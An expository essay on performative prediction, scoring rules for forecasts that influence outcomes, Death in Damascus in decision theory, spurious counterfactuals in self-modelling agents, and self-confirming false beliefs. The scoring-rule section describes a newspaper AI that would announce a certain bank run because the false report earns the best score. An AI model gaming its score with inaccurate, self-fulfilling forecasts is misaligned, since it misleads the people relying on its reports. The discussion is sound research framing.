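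We can make the traffic example continuous by letting f fall in a straight line from 0.9 at p = 0.45 to 0.1 at p = 0.55. The forecast p = 0.5 is now correct, but a small error in the forecast produces a larger one. If the forecaster announces 0.51, the actual probability is 0.42. Announcing 0.42 instead raises it to 0.9, and announcing 0.9 lowers it to 0.1. As with some pairs of shops, a solution exists, but repeatedly adjusting the forecast in this way never reaches it.

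*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some authors think the theorem seldom applies because society rarely reacts continuously. This seems too pessimistic when many people react at different thresholds, because their combined response can be nearly smooth. Their view is more plausible when one large institution acts on the forecast.

Measuring how much real forecasts change events is hard. After a surprisingly high US inflation figure in April 2024, the market's implied probability of an interest-rate cut in June fell from about 50 to 19.4 per cent in a day. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) uses this example to show how quickly traders can reclassify an outcome as unlikely. But everyone who saw the price could also see the inflation figure, so researchers would need an instrument, like the first shop's rent, to isolate the effect of the price.

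### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extends the problem to machine learning, where a model makes separate predictions about many people. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the bank lends to two groups of equal size. If it forecast a 50 per cent default rate for everyone, 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second would default. Raising or lowering a group's forecast by one percentage point moves its actual default rate by 0.2 points in the same direction. These numbers come from a version of Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin.

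The bank first forecasts a default rate of 60 per cent for the first group, and 62 per cent default. It retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 62 per cent, and then 62.4 per cent default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 62.5 per cent, where the default rate matches the forecast and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest average error when its own effect on outcomes is included. With squared error, the optimal forecast for the first group is 66.7 per cent, although only 63.3 per cent then default.

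This forecast is less accurate about the group, but it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.2344 to 0.2333. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means predicting well under current conditions, from steering, which means moving people towards conditions where prediction is easier.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people's reactions are weak enough. Let ε be the furthest the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Let β be the most the slope of the loss (the penalty for errors) can change when the data move by one unit, and let γ be the loss's minimum curvature. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For our bank, each round multiplies the distance by 0.2.

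Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. If the loss has no curvature, the model can switch between two extremes forever, however small ε is. In the traffic example with the sudden jump, retraining alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. A forecast of 0.5 is still optimal under squared error, even though it is 40 percentage points too high.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the distance between stable and optimal models as a separate question. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close if the loss is well behaved and the model's influence on the data is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the largest error of any model, even when retraining converges to it.

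If the bank's two groups are identical and the influence rises from 0.2 to 0.6, retraining converges to a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the bank instead predicts that everyone in one group will default and nobody in the other will, the actual default rates are 80 and 20 per cent and the error is 0.2. Among pairs of forecasts that are equally far from 50 per cent in opposite directions, the stable pair has the largest error. But a bank that chose the pair with the smallest error would create a difference in default rates between identical groups.

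Perdomo and colleagues treat the data that follow from a model as the result of a do-intervention on the model's parameters. They assume that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption leaves out borrowers who gradually learn how a bank works and change how they respond to it.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

A scoring rule scores a forecast against what then happens. The rule is strictly proper if reporting your true belief is the only way to get the highest expected score. Scoring by squared error, with smaller errors scoring higher, is strictly proper. However, the usual guarantee that honest reporting is best assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies conditional forecasts in settings where this assumption fails, and notes that a 1956 paper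 by McCarthy states the assumption explicitly.

Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.15 + 0.5p, where p is the probability the forecaster announces. The only correct forecast is 0.3, with an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster announces 0 instead, the probability of a run is 0.15 and the expected squared error is also 0.15, so the false report gets a better score. This false report also makes a run less likely, but squared-error scoring can just as easily reward one that makes a run more likely. If the probability of a run were 0.35 + 0.5p, the forecaster would get the best score by announcing 1, which would raise the probability of a run from 0.7 under the correct forecast to 0.85.

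Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives an incorrect forecast the highest expected score, even in some situations where there is a single correct forecast. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never correct, except perhaps when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

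In their own example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The correct forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected error of 0.09. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run is 0.946 and the expected error is 0.054. This is the best score available, so an AI that only maximised its score would announce that a run is certain.

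Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response functions. The Euclidean distance between the highest-scoring report and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10.

For events with two outcomes, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as we like to a correct forecast, provided there is a known limit on how steeply f can change. These rules have to reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions for accuracy near two thirds and only cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

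A different remedy is to stop the forecaster from optimising its influence. At each step, it treats the current probability of the event as fixed, reports that probability, and repeats the process after people have reacted. This is retraining again, and any forecast it settles on is correct. In the newspaper example, it settles at 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and at 0.9 from any above. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the starting point determines which correct forecast the AI reaches, rather than a goal the AI is serving. They also show that prediction markets come close to correct forecasts if each trader has little weight. But a bank run is still likely when the correct forecast is 0.9, so someone has to consider where the process starts.

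### Death in Damascus

People who predict their own choices can face the same problem as the traffic forecaster. Gibbard and Harper brought an old story about this into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that they will meet tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death's appointment book had already listed Aleppo, and Death finds him there.

Suppose the man knows that the book is right 99 per cent of the time. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) describes a version in which surviving is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. If the man thinks he will flee with probability x, the probability that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.01 + 0.98x. Causal decision theory uses this probability to compare the two cities, because nothing he does now can change the book.

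| His probability of fleeing | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Whichever option he is sure he will take, the other looks much better. Evidential decision theory avoids this problem. He expects 0.1 conditional on staying and −0.9 conditional on fleeing, so the theory recommends that he stay and avoid the loss from the journey.

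The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which a person treats their own leanings as evidence. When fleeing looks better, the man becomes more confident that he will flee. He then thinks Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive. If he adjusts continuously, his probability of fleeing settles at x = 0.449, where both options are worth 4.5. Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't follow from these payoffs and a 99 per cent accurate book. Without the penalty for fleeing, the probability would settle at one half.

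Philosophers disagree about the role of this equilibrium in rational choice. According to Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, and treats that state as a mixed decision, partly to stay and partly to flee. James Joyce holds that you should act only after using all the relevant free evidence, including evidence from your own deliberation. Armendt thinks neither is necessary, because causal decision theory gives the right advice for your beliefs at each moment, and you may have good reason to stop early if thinking longer takes too much time or effort. In practice, all three views lead you to pick one of the tied options. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal often depends on a mistaken calculation of expected utility, and tentatively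 defends Joyce's.

Andy Egan offers a similar case as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Mary is considering shooting her rival. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. At first she thinks she probably won't shoot and doesn't have the lesion, so shooting looks best. Egan finds it irrational to choose an act you expect to turn out badly. Armendt replies that once Mary leans towards shooting, she should suspect a lesion, and causal decision theory then tells her not to shoot. Egan's objection combines advice based on her first beliefs with beliefs she forms later. This answers Egan, but Mary's beliefs keep changing until shooting and not shooting look equally good, and the theory doesn't tell her which to choose.

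Wolfgang Schwarz gives a case where seeking the equilibrium is a mistake. Death predicts your choice correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister will kill you at once if you end up undecided. It seems better to commit to one city, even though you would then have a reason to prefer the other.

Arif Ahmed's coin-toss objection is harder to answer. Suppose the man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose the city, and Death can't foresee the toss. The coin would save him half the time. The blog post *Dicing with death* argues that the only equilibrium seems to be one where the man is undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. With Khan's payoffs, each city is worth 4.5 at equilibrium. The coin is also worth 4.5 before the fee, so he has no reason to pay. But if Death can also foresee how the man will break the tie, the man has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving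 without the coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the man should stay in Damascus, since Death will be wherever he goes. They argue that the causal reasoner treats the final decision as the one thing Death fails to predict. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that Joyce's theory turns into Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory if we add a step that should have no causal consequences. If the coin's fee is small, using the coin is better than staying, and functional decision theory can recommend it for the same reason that it recommends staying when there is no coin.

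### The five-and-ten problem

The man in Damascus can't settle on a prediction of his own choice. An agent that predicts its choice with complete certainty has a different problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program that knows its own code and its environment's code. The environment pays whatever amount the agent takes.

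The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. This rule looks safe because taking the $10 obviously pays more, but the agent would take the $5 if it found a proof of the sentence S, "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing".

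1. Suppose S has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

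The proof is valid, and everything the agent proves is true, but the agent is mistaken to use S to judge what it would get by taking the $10. Researchers call the second half of S a spurious counterfactual. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes similar uses of Löb's theorem as self-fulfilling prophecies, in which agents make an outcome happen because they have verified that it will.

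An ordinary causal graph avoids the problem, because do(take $10) leaves the environment's rule unchanged, so the agent gets $10. But someone must first draw the boundary between agent and environment. Demski and Garrabrant study agents that must find themselves in a description of the world that includes their own code, and possibly copies of it. Conditional probability doesn't help such an agent either, because it can't condition on an act it is certain not to take.

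*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, gives a version in which someone other than the agent supplies the proof. The agent checks the proof and acts on it, so a hostile adviser can mislead the agent without telling it anything false. Benson-Tilsen (2014) treats the problem as one of agents knowing too much about themselves.

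One proposed fix is for the agent to look for short proofs first and act on the first one that compares the two options. In the simple example, the agent quickly proves that taking the $10 pays more. But if the environment is harder to calculate, this proof gets longer, while the spurious one may stay short.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows another way short proofs can mislead. In its example, action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic can prove that doing so pays 10. If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, we would expect action 1 to pay 10. Yet there is a short proof that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. If the agent took action 1, arithmetic would have proved that the action pays 10, and therefore that arithmetic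 itself is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so action 1 would pay 0.

The "chicken rule" requires an agent to take any action that it proves it won't take. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* explains why this could help. If an agent offered $10 proved that it wouldn't take the money, the rule would make it take the money, so a consistent system can't contain that proof. The agent therefore can't prove that "I take the $10" is false and then infer anything at all from it.

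Agents that reason with probabilities can make the same mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent whose beliefs come from an imagined market of traders betting on mathematical statements. If a trader bets that an action would turn out badly, the agent may avoid that action, so the trader never loses the bet and can repeat it. The matching fix is to take every action occasionally at random, so that the agent has some evidence about each. However, this evidence comes from random actions, and a good predictor might respond differently when the agent acts on purpose.

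*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that an agent shouldn't infer an option's value from the fact that it chose that option. This is close to using the do-operator, and it is the right principle for choosing between the $5 and the $10, but the agent still has to find the boundary between itself and its environment.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

The trader's bet survives because the agent never tries the action the bet is about. People can keep a false belief about causes in the same way, without any unusual logic. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) defines a steady state as a set of beliefs and an action, where the action is the best one according to the beliefs and what the agent sees after taking it doesn't change those beliefs.

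In one of their examples, an imaginary tribe prays before dawn every day, convinced that the sun won't rise otherwise. Let P be 1 if they pray and S be 1 if the sun rises. The true equation is S = 1, but the tribe believes S = P. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 and praying costs 1, so that utility is 10S − P.

| Action | What the tribe expects | What would happen | Expected utility | Actual utility |
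|---|---|---|---|---|
| pray | sunrise | sunrise | 9 | 9 |
| don't pray | no sunrise | sunrise | 0 | 10 |

The two models make the same prediction for do(P = 1) and differ only in their predictions for do(P = 0). The tribe therefore prays every morning, sees the sunrise it expected, and never learns that it could have had 10. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare performatively stable models to echo chambers for a similar reason, since the data that result from using such a model never count against it.

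Sometimes the action that looks best under a mistaken model exposes the mistake. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting it to eliminate them. People start breeding cobras for the money, some escape, and the number of snakes rises. The governor expected a utility of −1 and gets −5, so he has to revise his model.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent eventually reaches a steady state, though possibly a mistaken one, if chance plays no part and the agent always includes the true model among those it could come to believe. If chance does play a part, the agent may never settle. Suppose two levers each pay out half the time. An agent is sure that one lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the other 50, but doesn't know which is which. If it keeps pulling the right-hand lever, it wins half the time and concludes that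 the left-hand one must be better. After enough pulls of the left-hand lever, it concludes the opposite. It switches between them forever because its beliefs don't include the possibility that both levers pay out equally often.

The tribe would keep praying even if it were willing to experiment, because it is certain of its model and so expects to learn nothing from skipping a prayer. Halpern and colleagues therefore also describe agents who suspect that their model is incomplete and value discovering something unforeseen. Suppose each day counts for 0.9 as much as the day before. Praying forever is then worth 90 to the tribe, and skipping one prayer is worth 81 if the tribe's model is right. If the tribe values a discovery at 100, which is what giving up prayer would actually be worth, it should skip a prayer only if it thinks the chance of a discovery is above 47 per cent.
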